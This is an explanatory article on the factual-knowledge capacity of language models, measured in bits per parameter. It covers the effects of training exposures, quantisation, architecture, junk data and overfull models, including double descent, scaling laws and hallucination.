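Basareh and colleagues used a statistical test to reject the main alternative, in which width grows as a power of N. The number of attention and MLP weights grows with the square of the width, and therefore only with the square of log N. They contrast this with the linear growth in earlier experiments, and suggest that language models may hold much more knowledge than those experiments indicate.

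But the counting limit applies to all trainable parameters together, and the embedding table grew along with the dataset. The largest case works out as follows:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | (16,640 entities + 3 relations) × width 19 | 316,217 parameters |
| Rest of the model | 12 × 19² + 15 × 19 | 4,617 parameters |
| Information | 49,920 facts × log2 16,640 | about 700,000 bits |
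| Bits per parameter | 700,000 / 320,834 | 2.18 |

The embedding table holds 99% of the parameters, and the overall figure is close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found.

A constant number of bits per parameter would produce this slow growth in width. Each new entity adds three facts of log2 n bits each and one row whose length is the width. If each parameter stores 2.2 bits and nearly all parameters are in the table, the row needs 3 log2 n / 2.2 numbers. This gives a width of 19.1 for 16,640 entities and 17.8 for 8,320. The measured widths were 19 and 17.3.

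In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues shrank the table while keeping the number of facts at 9,216. They used fewer entities and more relations. The last two columns follow from the widths they found.

| Entities | Relations | Smallest width | Share of parameters in the table | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6 | 99% | 2.2 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 94% | 2.1 |
| 576 | 16 | 38 | 56% | 2.1 |
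| 96 | 96 | 45 | 26% | 1.8 |

With fewer rows in the table, the attention and MLP weights must store more of the facts, so the model has to be wider. The required width rose more than sevenfold, while the bits per parameter changed by less than a fifth. Basareh and colleagues note that this experiment doesn't test whether width would still grow logarithmically if the table's size were fixed. The counting limit implies that logarithmic growth could not continue indefinitely, because the number of parameters would then grow far more slowly than the information.

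### Depth and the search for good training settings

Adding blocks also seems to bring diminishing returns if we count only facts. At a width of 8, a model with one block could memorise 730 facts and one with 16 blocks could memorise 4,850, or 6.6 times as many. Basareh and colleagues rejected linear growth but could not tell whether the number of facts grew as a logarithm or as a power of the number of blocks.

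By contrast, bits per total parameter changed only from 2.0 to 1.9, with values of up to 2.4 in between. Including the table, the model grew from about 2,860 parameters to 26,900, or 9.4 times. The information grew from about 5,800 bits to 51,700, or 8.9 times, because each fact had more possible answers in the larger set. The deeper models may also have needed more training. Half of the successful one-block runs finished within 51% of the permitted steps, compared with 77% to 91% for deeper models.

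The search for training settings affected the results much more. Basareh and colleagues tried 60 combinations for each way of lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps. They also varied weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and the time over which the learning rate fell. When they adjusted only the learning rate and the number of facts per step, the required width grew roughly as N^0.75, so the number of attention and MLP weights had to grow faster than the number of facts.

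Selecting the facts for each step at random also caused problems, because one unlucky selection could undo some of the learning. Using every fact in every step solved this and gave each fact up to 40,000 exposures. Even with this much training and tuning, the models levelled off at about 2.2 bits per parameter. This suggests that the biography experiments did not get about 2 bits per parameter mainly because they used only 1,000 exposures.

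The full search also helped models use regular patterns in the facts. If a relation such as "sibling of" always holds in both directions, half the facts follow from the other half. Models then needed less width, but only when the training settings were good enough for them to find the pattern.

A test of a newer design, OLMo-3, suggests that 2.2 bits per parameter may not be the maximum for this task. OLMo-3 memorised 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while GPT-2 needed a width of about 14. OLMo-3 would have stored about 5.3 bits per parameter if it used one table for both input and output, or about 2.7 if it used two separate tables. Both figures are above the 2.1 bits per parameter that GPT-2 stored for the same facts.

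### Why the estimates differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Morris and colleagues | Basareh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Biographies in English | Random strings | Random three-part facts |
| Credit for partly known answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Embedding table | Only the rows in use | All rows | All rows |
| Exposures | 1,000 | About 2 billion divided by the number of strings | Up to 40,000 |
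| Bits per parameter | 2.0 to 2.3 at best | 2.9 to 3.9 with 16-bit weights | 2.0 to 2.2 for 1,560 facts or more |

One important difference is that the random-string test counts every token as stored information, while the biography test counts only names and attributes. A model trained on the biographies also has to learn English sentences and which words belong to which attribute, but the test doesn't count the capacity this uses.

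The uncounted information can be large. In one version of the experiment, each person had a single biography with fixed wording. Each of its six sentences was chosen from 50 templates, and the sentences were put in random order. These choices add about 43 bits per person, almost as much as the attributes contain. The models still stored nearly 2 bits of names and attributes per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that these models also used some capacity to memorise the sentence structures, so their total storage was probably higher than measured.

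The tasks also require different kinds of recall. When a model continues a random string, the same tokens always come before the one it predicts. A model of the biographies has to produce a birth date after many different sentences, with only the name to identify the person. This flexibility plausibly takes up capacity, but the fixed biographies are evidence against it as the main explanation. They removed most of the variation, and their facts were almost impossible to extract with questions, yet the measured capacity fell slightly instead of rising.

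Counting partly learned data explains little of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter, because both estimates include such data. Requiring complete recall doesn't seem to lower capacity much either. Morris and colleagues found that a model with 929,000 parameters memorised 99.5% of a set of random strings, or 3.4 bits per parameter. In the biography test, models stored 1.8 bits per parameter when they had learned almost every fact, and at most 2.3 when some facts could be partly learned.

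Estimates of bits per parameter can change a great deal depending on which parameters are counted. Allen-Zhu and Li left out the embedding rows of tokens that never appear in the biographies. Only 3,275 of about 50,000 tokens appear, so they counted 88 million parameters in the smallest standard GPT-2 instead of 124 million. If that model stored 2 bits per counted parameter, it would store 1.4 bits per parameter with the full embedding table included.

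Bits stored per parameter also depend on which parameters training can change. Tan and colleagues froze a model's original weights and trained small sets of additional ones, called LoRA adapters. About 37,000 new parameters stored 3.06 bits each when attached to the MLPs, but only 2.03 when attached to attention. In another test, an adapter on a frozen random model stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the frozen output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%. Adding one trainable number that scaled up the outputs raised the figure to 3.23. A low result can therefore come from a single bottleneck elsewhere in the network rather than a lack of space in the weights.

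Training time matters most when a model is close to its capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured how long small transformers took to memorise random answers. The time grew exponentially with the share of the model's estimated capacity that the answers filled. According to its formula, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes through the data, and filling half takes about 3,100. An experiment that stops after a fixed number of passes therefore tends to underestimate capacity.

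Song and Ye used a measure of memorisation based on the one by Morris and colleagues, but found a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter in two-block transformers that predicted one random answer from a sequence of four tokens. This capacity is less than a quarter of the random-string figure, and the difference has no established explanation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the range for language models, which fits the larger experiments described here. But Song and Ye's result shows that a new type of model or task may fall outside this range.

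### How to interpret an average of 2 bits

An estimate of 2 bits per parameter applies to a model that has learned about as much as it can hold. A model with 500 million parameters that has learned every fact in a dataset about a million invented people stores 55 million bits, or 0.11 bits per parameter. This figure is low because the dataset contains too little information to fill the model's capacity.

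Two bits per parameter is an average, and it doesn't mean that each weight contains two particular bits that someone could read out. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last block from models close to their storage limit and measured the remaining knowledge. If each of L blocks had held an equal and separate share, a fraction of 1 − 1/L would have remained, but the actual amount could be much smaller. They compare this to a safe with several combination locks, where losing one number makes the others useless. The average also doesn't mean that a weight needs only four possible values. Rounding trained weights to 16 values destroyed more than half of the models' capacity.

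The perceptron limit is also 2 bits per weight, but nobody has derived the measured figure from it for models that have many layers, choose among thousands of tokens and learn by gradient descent. Morris and colleagues cite the perceptron result as a precedent, but their own models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Until a theory explains why the measured figure differs between tasks, the match is best treated as a coincidence.

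## What makes a model fall short of its capacity?

Models stored 2 bits per parameter in experiments that repeated every fact 1,000 times and included little other text. Conditions are less favourable in ordinary training, where many facts appear only rarely and are mixed with text that is not worth remembering. Engineers also often round the finished weights to save memory. A network's design affects how much it stores too, mainly because some designs learn facts more slowly than others.

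### Too few exposures

When Allen-Zhu and Li cut exposures to each fact from 1,000 to 100, their best models stored about 1 bit per parameter instead of 2, so the 47.6 bits about one person took up about 48 parameters instead of 24. Exposures count how often a fact appears during training, not how many times the model passes through the data. One pass through a large collection of web pages might repeat the capital of the United States a million times and mention an obscure village once. The same model can therefore store common facts efficiently and rare ones poorly.

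A likely reason is that facts share weights. A training step that improves one fact slightly disturbs others, so a model needs many repetitions to find weights that suit them all. Finding such weights gets harder as the model fills up, which fits Song and Ye's finding that training time rises steeply as a model approaches its capacity.

Another study measured the effect of repetition on real facts. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used a commercial table of 10 million companies, with facts such as a company's founding date or legal representative. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could learn with at least 95% of its answers exactly right. For a fixed number of passes, capacity grew in proportion to model size. For a fixed size, it followed

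capacity = C* − a·e^(−b × passes)

where C* is the final capacity and a and b are constants. Models memorised almost nothing accurately in fewer than 35 passes and levelled off at about 1,000. As a check, Lu and colleagues gave a model 10% more facts than its estimated C*, and it still had not learned them all after 3,000 passes.

Their estimate for memorising Wikidata in 100 passes was 1,000 billion parameters for 15 billion facts, or about 67 parameters per fact, excluding embeddings. If a typical fact carried 20 bits, enough to pick one of a million answers, 150 billion parameters would be enough at 2 bits per parameter, or 300 billion at 1 bit. The criticism by Basareh and colleagues that these models were undertrained is therefore fair if the estimate is taken as a storage limit. The estimate is more reasonable as a forecast for facts that appear only 100 times, but it extrapolates far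 beyond the largest model in the study, which had 308 million parameters excluding embeddings.

### Storing the same fact twice

A model can also use up capacity by storing one fact in several forms. Lu and colleagues trained models to name a company's legal representative and to name the company from the representative. Learning both directions for the same companies was as hard as learning each direction for a different set of companies, although the second direction added almost no information. They found the same for facts that a model could have calculated, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes. Models did save space when two related facts had the same subject, such as a company's type and the code for that type.

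Rewording alone seems to reduce capacity only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li had the language model Llama 2 write 40 versions of each biography, and they attribute the small drop in capacity to irrelevant details that Llama 2 added. A larger change of format may reduce capacity more. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), models with 35 million parameters learned facts about 15,000 invented people from biographies, from questions and answers, or from both. The two formats competed for capacity even though they contained the same facts.

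Questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the mother of Anna's boss?", may also require a model to store the same fact twice. A transformer's blocks run in a fixed order, so a fact stored in an early block is no longer available once a later block has computed who the boss is. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) found that the amount models learned was most consistent with their using a separate function for each step. The paper calls this evidence inconclusive, partly because the analysis assumes a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, while the models reached only about 1.6 on single-fact questions.

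### Rounding the weights after training

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small set of values so that it takes fewer bits to store. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, a 4-bit weight 16, and a ternary weight three, so a ternary weight can store at most log2 3, or about 1.58, bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 16-bit numbers and then rounded the weights using GPTQ, a common method that uses sample texts to reduce the error from rounding. Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference, even for models storing 2 bits per parameter. These models therefore used a quarter of the 8 bits that the counting limit allows. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

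A 4-bit weight can take sixteen values, which is enough to store 2 bits, so the counting limit doesn't explain this loss. The loss probably occurs because rounding moves the weights away from the combination learned in training, and the errors add up across facts that share those weights. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that good 4-bit models might need to be trained with rounded weights from the start.

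### Training with low-precision weights

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, tested that suggestion with the same kind of biographies. During this type of training, the network calculates with rounded weights while the training program updates more precise copies of them, so the network can adjust to the rounding as it learns. The table shows bits per parameter for models with 27 million parameters after 1,000 exposures. The "short cooldown" models kept a high learning rate for 90% of training and then lowered it, while the standard schedule lowers it gradually throughout.

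| Weights | Rounded after training | Trained at this precision, standard schedule | Trained at this precision, short cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8-bit | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4-bit | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3-bit | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

With a short cooldown, 4-bit models stored about 70% as much as the best 16-bit models in roughly a quarter of the memory, so most of the loss from rounding to 4 bits is avoidable. The figure for 4-bit rounding is also much lower here than the 0.7 that Allen-Zhu and Li found, so the loss depends heavily on the models and the details of the rounding.

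Under the standard schedule, ternary models gained capacity at first, then lost most of it before training ended. The smallest models finished with 36% of the 16-bit figure, but the largest, with 47 million parameters, finished with only 6%. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the collapse to the month of birth, which the models never learned to predict. As the learning rate passed slowly through a certain range, the output weights for the 12 months grew without limit, and the models assigned extremely high probabilities to wrong months.

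This matters because a confident wrong answer can have a loss of hundreds of bits in the biography test, compared with 3.6 bits for a blind guess among 12 months. A loss that large cancels the credit for other facts the model still knows. The models' other predictions hardly changed, and a measure based on compression, like the one Morris and colleagues used, showed no drop. Paudel and Sheshappanavar therefore leave open how much knowledge the models lost. Removing the month from the biographies, or making it predictable from the person's first name, prevented the collapse.

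With a short cooldown, ternary models stored about a quarter as much as 16-bit models at all three sizes tested. That is still well below the 1.58 bits a ternary weight could hold, and the remaining gap is unexplained. The largest models tested had 50 million parameters, so the experiments don't show how much large low-precision models can store.

### Designs that learn more slowly

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a transformer's design made little difference to how much it stored after 1,000 exposures. The Llama and Mistral designs stored about as much per parameter as GPT-2, except in very small models. So did versions of GPT-2 with much smaller MLPs or none at all, which shows that attention weights can store facts too.

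Differences between architectures appeared at 100 exposures. Removing the MLPs reduced capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5, although shrinking them to a quarter of their size had almost no effect. GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much per parameter as Llama and Mistral. Allen-Zhu and Li changed the Llama design back towards GPT-2 one part at a time and found that the gated MLP caused the gap in larger models. A gated MLP multiplies its inputs by two separate matrices, applies a nonlinear function to one result, and multiplies the two results together.

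Gated MLPs learn more slowly and less stably, but they don't seem to have a lower storage limit, since the difference disappears with more training. *Architecture Design and the Magic of Canon Layers* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) supports this explanation with a later experiment, which added small layers that mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. These layers increased the number of parameters by less than half a percent, but sped up learning enough to recover about half the capacity gated MLPs had lost at 100 exposures.

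Linear models, which replace ordinary attention with a running summary of fixed size, can learn facts faster than transformers. When Allen-Zhu gave both types of model the same mixing layers, linear models stored about 40% more knowledge after 100 exposures, but transformers could reason through two to four times as many steps.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to one or a few of them. This gives the model more parameters without using all of them on every token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version of GPT-2 with 32 experts per block. With a width of n, each block had 4n² attention weights and 64n² expert weights. Each token used all the attention weights but only one expert, which had 2n² weights, so it used 6n² of the block's 68n² weights, or 8.8%.

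Nearly all the experts' weights can store facts, even though most are idle on any given token. Capacity per total parameter fell only 1.3-fold with 1,000 exposures and 1.5-fold with 100. It would have fallen about 11-fold if capacity depended only on the number of weights used per token.

Allen-Zhu (2025) later reported a much larger loss, with a 32-expert model learning as little as a tenth as much as an ordinary one in 100 exposures. The two results are hard to reconcile, but both show that these models need more training to reach their capacity. This may be because each token mainly trains the experts that process it, so each expert is trained on fewer tokens. The mixing layers again recovered at least half of the loss.

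### Using the same layers several times

A looped model uses the same parameters several times on each token, whereas a mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* compared models of 1 million to 40 million parameters that ran through their blocks once or four times, and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter in both cases.

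Looping helped when the models had to combine what they knew. In one test, they solved long arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing down any steps. The table shows their accuracy on the longest expressions, which had 24 operations.

| Model | Block calculations per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, used once | 2 | 7.5% |
| 2 blocks, used six times | 12 | 78.0% |
| 12 blocks, used once | 12 | 34.8% |

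The looped model did better than the 12-block model even though it had far fewer parameters. One plausible reason is that looping makes the same stored facts available at every step, so the model doesn't need copies in later blocks. A looped model can therefore do well on questions that combine facts, even if it stores no more of them.

### Memory layers and lookup tables

Some newer designs store information in large tables outside the ordinary weights. A memory layer has a long list of trainable keys and values. It compares the current vector with the keys and retrieves only the values whose keys match best, so the list can grow without much extra computation. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) built such layers with up to 128 billion parameters. Their models outperformed ordinary models that used more than twice as much computation, with the largest gains on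 factual tasks. They also outperformed mixture-of-experts models with the same computation and number of parameters.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses the text itself to find table entries. A fixed formula called a hash function converts the last few tokens into a row number, so a phrase such as "New York City" always leads to the same row. Because different phrases can share a row, Engram looks up each phrase in several tables with different hash functions. Two phrases are unlikely to share a row in all of them. The surrounding context then determines how much of the retrieved information the network adds.

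Because the row numbers depend only on the tokens, a computer can fetch the rows before the network needs them. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) uses this to keep the tables in cheaper memory outside the main processors.

The counting limit also applies to these tables. Better scores on factual tasks don't show that a table parameter stores more bits than an ordinary weight, and the main advantage may be that table parameters take less computation to use. Experiments by Basareh and colleagues give some reason to expect similar storage per parameter, since the embedding tables held most of the facts at about 2 bits per parameter.

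### Useless text in the training data

Mixing useful facts with junk can also greatly reduce capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li took one eighth of the training tokens from useful biographies and seven eighths from junk biographies of 100 million other people. The junk biographies looked just like the useful ones, but each person in them appeared less than once on average, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. The table compares capacity for the useful facts with the capacity of about 1 bit per parameter reached after 100 exposures without junk.

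| Other seven eighths of the text | Exposures to useful facts | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 20 times lower |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 1,000 people, repeated very often | 100 | Unchanged |
| 100 million people, with useful text labelled | 100 | 2 times lower |
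| 100 million people, with useful text labelled | 300 | Unchanged |

Even after 1,000 exposures, the models trained with unlabelled junk stored less than models trained without junk had stored after 100. Junk biographies that kept repeating the same 1,000 people did no harm, so the amount of other text was not itself the problem. A model soon learns the repeated biographies, and they then change its weights little. Biographies of new people keep changing the weights and can overwrite useful facts before the model sees those facts again. Lu and colleagues observed similar overwriting when they trained a model on one set of facts and then on another.

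The label was a special token at the start of every useful biography. The training data didn't explain the token, but the model could learn that the facts after it came up again and were worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting a website's name, such as "wikipedia.org", in front of each of its pages. Real web pages already differ in style and subject, which may give a model some of the same information, so unlabelled junk could do less damage in practice than in this experiment.

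## What happens when there is more to learn than a model can hold?

When a training set contains more information than a model can store, the model retains less about each example and relies more on patterns that many examples share. All modern language models are in this position. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the rate measured with random strings, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues describe a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they estimate at about 7 terabytes of text. That estimate works out to less than half a byte per token. A token of English averages about four characters, so the raw text would be closer to 60 terabytes.

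Much of that text is predictable, so its information content is smaller than its size on disk. If a good model needs 3 bits to encode an average token, 15 trillion tokens contain 45 trillion bits. That is still about 1,600 times as much as the model can hold.

### From memorising passages to learning patterns

Morris and colleagues trained small models on web text to see what happens as the training set grows beyond what a model can memorise. They cut the text into passages of 64 tokens and removed duplicates. A model can partly predict text it has never seen, so they compared each small model with a reference model trained on much more text. For example, if the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the small model needs only 150, the small model has memorised 50 bits about that passage. If the small model needs more bits than the reference model, its memorisation of that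 passage is counted as zero.

The amount memorised rose with the size of the training set until the model was full, and then fell. Part of the fall comes from the method, because a small model that has to cover more text predicts each passage less well than the large reference model, so more passages count as not memorised. The result shows that the models stopped fitting individual passages, but it doesn't measure how many bits they used for general patterns instead.

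The models' loss on new text also rose as the training set approached a model's capacity, then fell quickly once the training set exceeded it. Researchers call this double descent, because the error falls, rises and falls again as the model or the dataset grows. The final drop began at around 100,000 passages, depending on the size of the model, and this roughly matches the capacity estimate. At 5 bits per token, a passage contains 320 bits, so a model with 10 million parameters could hold about 112,000 passages.

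A possible explanation, proposed by Morris and colleagues, is that a model with free capacity can lower its training loss by storing each passage separately, which doesn't help it predict new text. Once it runs out of capacity, it can only improve by storing what passages have in common. They inferred this from the timing of the change and did not examine what the weights contained.

Henighan and colleagues had described a similar transition in 2023, using toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues. The networks represented individual data points in superposition, as overlapping directions, when the training set was small, and represented the underlying features that way when it was large.

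The change also affects whether anyone can tell what a model trained on. A common test guesses that a passage was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Morris and colleagues tried this test on a 1.56-billion-parameter model trained on different numbers of passages. The second column below shows the model's capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter, divided by the number of passages.

| Training passages | Capacity per passage | Test score (guessing = 0.5) |
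|---|---|---|
| 18.9 million | 297 bits | 0.96 |
| 76.8 million | 73 bits | 0.71 |
| 170.7 million | 33 bits | 0.55 |

The 8-billion-parameter model in the opening example has only about 0.12 bits of capacity for every 64 tokens of training data, so this test should fail on an average passage. It could still succeed on passages that appeared many times, which Morris and colleagues did not study because they had removed all repetition from their data.

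They also gave models the first half of a passage and checked whether they could complete it. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training passage. Those trained on large datasets completed some, but no more often than passages they had never seen, so completing a passage doesn't prove that a model memorised it.

### Why capacity alone doesn't predict grokking

Morris and colleagues call the start of generalisation "grokking". The word usually refers to a delay within a single training run, in which a network gets its training examples right long before it can handle new ones. Song and Ye found that many networks with enough capacity to memorise their training sets don't show this delay, so capacity alone doesn't determine it.

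Their networks learned division modulo a prime number. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 times 5 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Each network trained on half of all possible pairs of numbers, leaving the other half for testing. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 answers, which would contain about 43,000 bits if they were random. At the capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter mentioned earlier, memorising them takes about 55,000 parameters. Forcing the fitted line through zero raises the estimated capacity to 0.830 bits per parameter and lowers the number of parameters needed to about 52,000.

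The smallest networks learned neither the training examples nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones learned both at the same time. Only the largest memorised the examples first and learned the rule later. With the prime 107, a network of about 137,000 parameters could store nearly three times the information in its training set, yet in at least one of its ten runs it learned the rule without delay.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between learning and memorising. They measured how long each network took to learn division and to memorise an equal amount of random data. Larger networks did both faster, but memorisation sped up more. Grokking began near the size at which memorising became faster than learning division. Across ten primes, the predicted and actual sizes had a rank correlation of 0.99, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted.

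Larger primes give a network more to memorise, so the fitted formulas predicted that above a prime of about 168, no network of any size would grok in every run. Five networks still grokked in every run at primes between 173 and 191, but none of those tested did at 193, 197 or 199. The predicted boundary was too low, but the trend was right. These are small networks trained on one arithmetic task, and Song and Ye had to recalibrate the prediction when they changed the training settings. Their results show that a network with room to memorise may still learn the rule first if the rule is quicker to learn.

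### Does superposition explain scaling laws?

Larger language models have predictably lower losses. The part of the loss that depends on size falls as a power of the number of parameters, a pattern known as a neural scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) suggest in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that interference between features is a major cause of this pattern. Their explanation concerns the features a layer represents, not the number of bits in its weights.

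The squared overlap of two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions averages 1/n. The squared error from interference is a sum of these squared overlaps, so if a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, doubling its width should halve this error.

To test this, Liu and colleagues trained toy networks with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing the training rule. One version pulled all weights towards zero, which made the network drop rare features. Another pulled each feature's vector towards length 1, which made the network represent all the features.

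Networks with little superposition represented only the most common features, and their loss came from the ones they left out. The loss follows a power law in the network's width only if the feature frequencies also follow a power law. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/n^(α − 1), where n is the width. With α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

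With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/n for many different frequency distributions, as long as the frequencies were not too unequal. Only about n²/2 directions can keep their overlaps close to the minimum, so rarer features have larger overlaps. When α is above about 1.5, these rare features cause most of the loss, which then falls as 1/n^(2(α − 1)). Liu and colleagues found this rule by experiment and did not fully derive it. Token frequencies in text have an α close to 1, well within the range where the loss should fall as 1/n.

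They then looked at four families of published language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the models' output directions for different tokens fell roughly as 1/n. To the losses, they fitted the formula

loss = C/n^a + a constant

where the constant depends on the model family and the test text. The best value of a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, an earlier family of models from DeepMind, imply a value of 0.88 ± 0.06.

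Both exponents are close to 1, but other mechanisms predict the same value. Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore had themselves proposed one with two colleagues in 2024. If many neurons do the same job with independent errors, averaging n of them reduces the squared error by a factor of n, without any superposition. Other researchers have derived a 1/n law for networks that grow while the dataset stays fixed. Liu and colleagues argue that these explanations apply to models with more capacity than their data require, unlike language models. That argument is reasonable, but the exponent alone does not show which mechanism is responsible.

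The overlaps don't settle the question either, because untrained random directions also have squared overlaps of 1/n. The wider models are also deeper. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss due to limited depth shrinks at about the same rate as the loss due to limited width, since designers roughly balance the two. A better test would vary the amount of superposition in language models of the same width and measure the effect on the loss, as the toy experiments did.

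### Why a small memory produces confident false answers

Language models often give false answers confidently, which researchers call hallucination. A model without room for all its facts could in principle store only some of them and decline to answer questions about the rest. But Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that hallucinating can be the best use of limited memory.

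A memory that has to recognise N true statements among a vast number of plausible ones must accept all the true ones, but may also accept a share q of the false ones. One way to build such a memory is to try random rules, each of which accepts any given statement with probability q, until one accepts all N facts. A random rule does so with probability q^N, so the search takes about 1/q^N attempts. Recording which rule worked takes N log2(1/q) bits, or log2(1/q) bits per fact. Guo and Li prove that no such memory can use fewer bits if the facts are random and make up a tiny share of all plausible statements.

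With 10 bits per fact, the memory must accept at least one false statement in 1,024. With 4 bits, it must accept one in 16. It can accept fewer if it also rejects some of the facts. If it accepts a share r of the facts, the number of bits it needs per fact is

r log2(r/q) + (1 − r) log2((1 − r)/(1 − q))

The table shows what this formula allows with 4 bits per fact.

| Facts accepted | False statements accepted |
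|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3% |
| 75% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 0.0002% |

A more cautious model gives fewer false answers, but it also refuses some questions it could have answered correctly. As the number of plausible statements grows without limit, only a memory that rejects every statement can avoid ever accepting a false one.

Guo and Li also consider a memory that reports a confidence between 0 and 1 and is trained with a logarithmic penalty on errors, as language models usually are. The best solution gives all facts the same high score, gives most false statements a score of 0, and gives the remaining false statements the same score as the facts. The memory would need more bits to distinguish these remaining statements from the facts. If true and false statements are equally common in training and the memory has 4 bits per fact, the shared score is 94%. No cut-off can remove the false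 statements with this score without also removing the facts.

Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. A complete list of the strings would take about 58 bits per string, far more than the networks could hold. As predicted, the networks scored some strings that were not on the list as high as those that were. For a network with one parameter per string, the scores came within about 12% of the theoretical limit, measured in bits. They also trained adapters on a language model with 2 billion parameters to recognise ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, and random 13-digit numbers. Those results were within 14 to 22% of the limit.

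The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The facts follow no pattern, so the model cannot infer one from another.
- True statements are rare among plausible ones.
- Every statement outside the stored set counts as false, so the model never has to guess about facts it hasn't seen.
- The memory available for these facts is too small to list them exactly.

Guo and Li defend the last assumption, even for a model with billions of parameters, by arguing that most of a model's capacity goes to language and other regular patterns, which lower the training loss more than rare facts do. In their adapter experiments, the model used only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter for the numbers it had to recognise.

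The conclusion weakens if any of these assumptions fails. Real facts often have patterns, and a model can reject many false statements as implausible. A model that can look facts up in a document doesn't need to store them. More training on the facts can also increase the memory available for them, and each additional bit per fact halves the share of false statements that the memory has to accept.

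The experiments trained models to judge whether a statement was true, but people usually ask a model to produce an answer. How well the first ability carries over to the second depends on the number of possible answers. If a question has 1,000 candidates and the memory uses 10 bits per fact, accepting one false statement in 1,024, it will accept about one wrong candidate along with the right one. With 20 bits per fact, it would accept a wrong candidate for only about one question in 1,000.

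There are also explanations for hallucination other than limited memory. Kalai and colleagues (2025) emphasise facts that a model never encountered in training, about which it can only guess. Guo and Li exclude that cause to show that false answers can occur without it. We can't tell from their theorem what share of a commercial model's errors comes from each source.

### Factual recall in released models

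Researchers can control everything a model sees when they train it on invented facts, but with released models they have to infer what the model has stored from its answers. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of the company Pine AI put 1,400 factual questions to 201 models. Many are about when an obscure institution opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li aimed to choose facts that a model can only know by having stored them.

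The questions fall into seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to very rare facts. Bojie Li sorted them using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six could answer. A model's score is its share of correct answers, averaged across the tiers, with no penalty for wrong ones.

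Among 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. A linear fit to the logarithm of size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

Some of this fit comes from the way the tiers were built. If the sorting worked perfectly, the first marker model would score one seventh, the second two sevenths, and so on. Those scores alone would produce a slope of about 17 points per tenfold increase in size, based on the five marker models with published parameter counts. The choice of markers therefore largely determines the slope, but it doesn't guarantee that dozens of other models, from 19 developers, would fall close to the same line.

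Across mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while the number used per token explained 41%. This agrees with the controlled experiments in which idle experts still stored facts.

Newer models did not score detectably higher on rare facts than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models of a fixed size improved by about 2 points a month. Developers have therefore found ways to get much better reasoning from the same number of parameters, but not much better recall of rare facts. The result doesn't rule out slow progress. At the upper end of the interval, a year of progress would raise scores as much as making a model about 1.8 times larger.

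We would expect this result if the models had no room for more facts, but it doesn't prove that they were full. They may have seen the rare facts too few times to learn them. Larger models also memorise faster, as Song and Ye found, so they could learn more rare facts from the same few exposures even if no model had run out of space.

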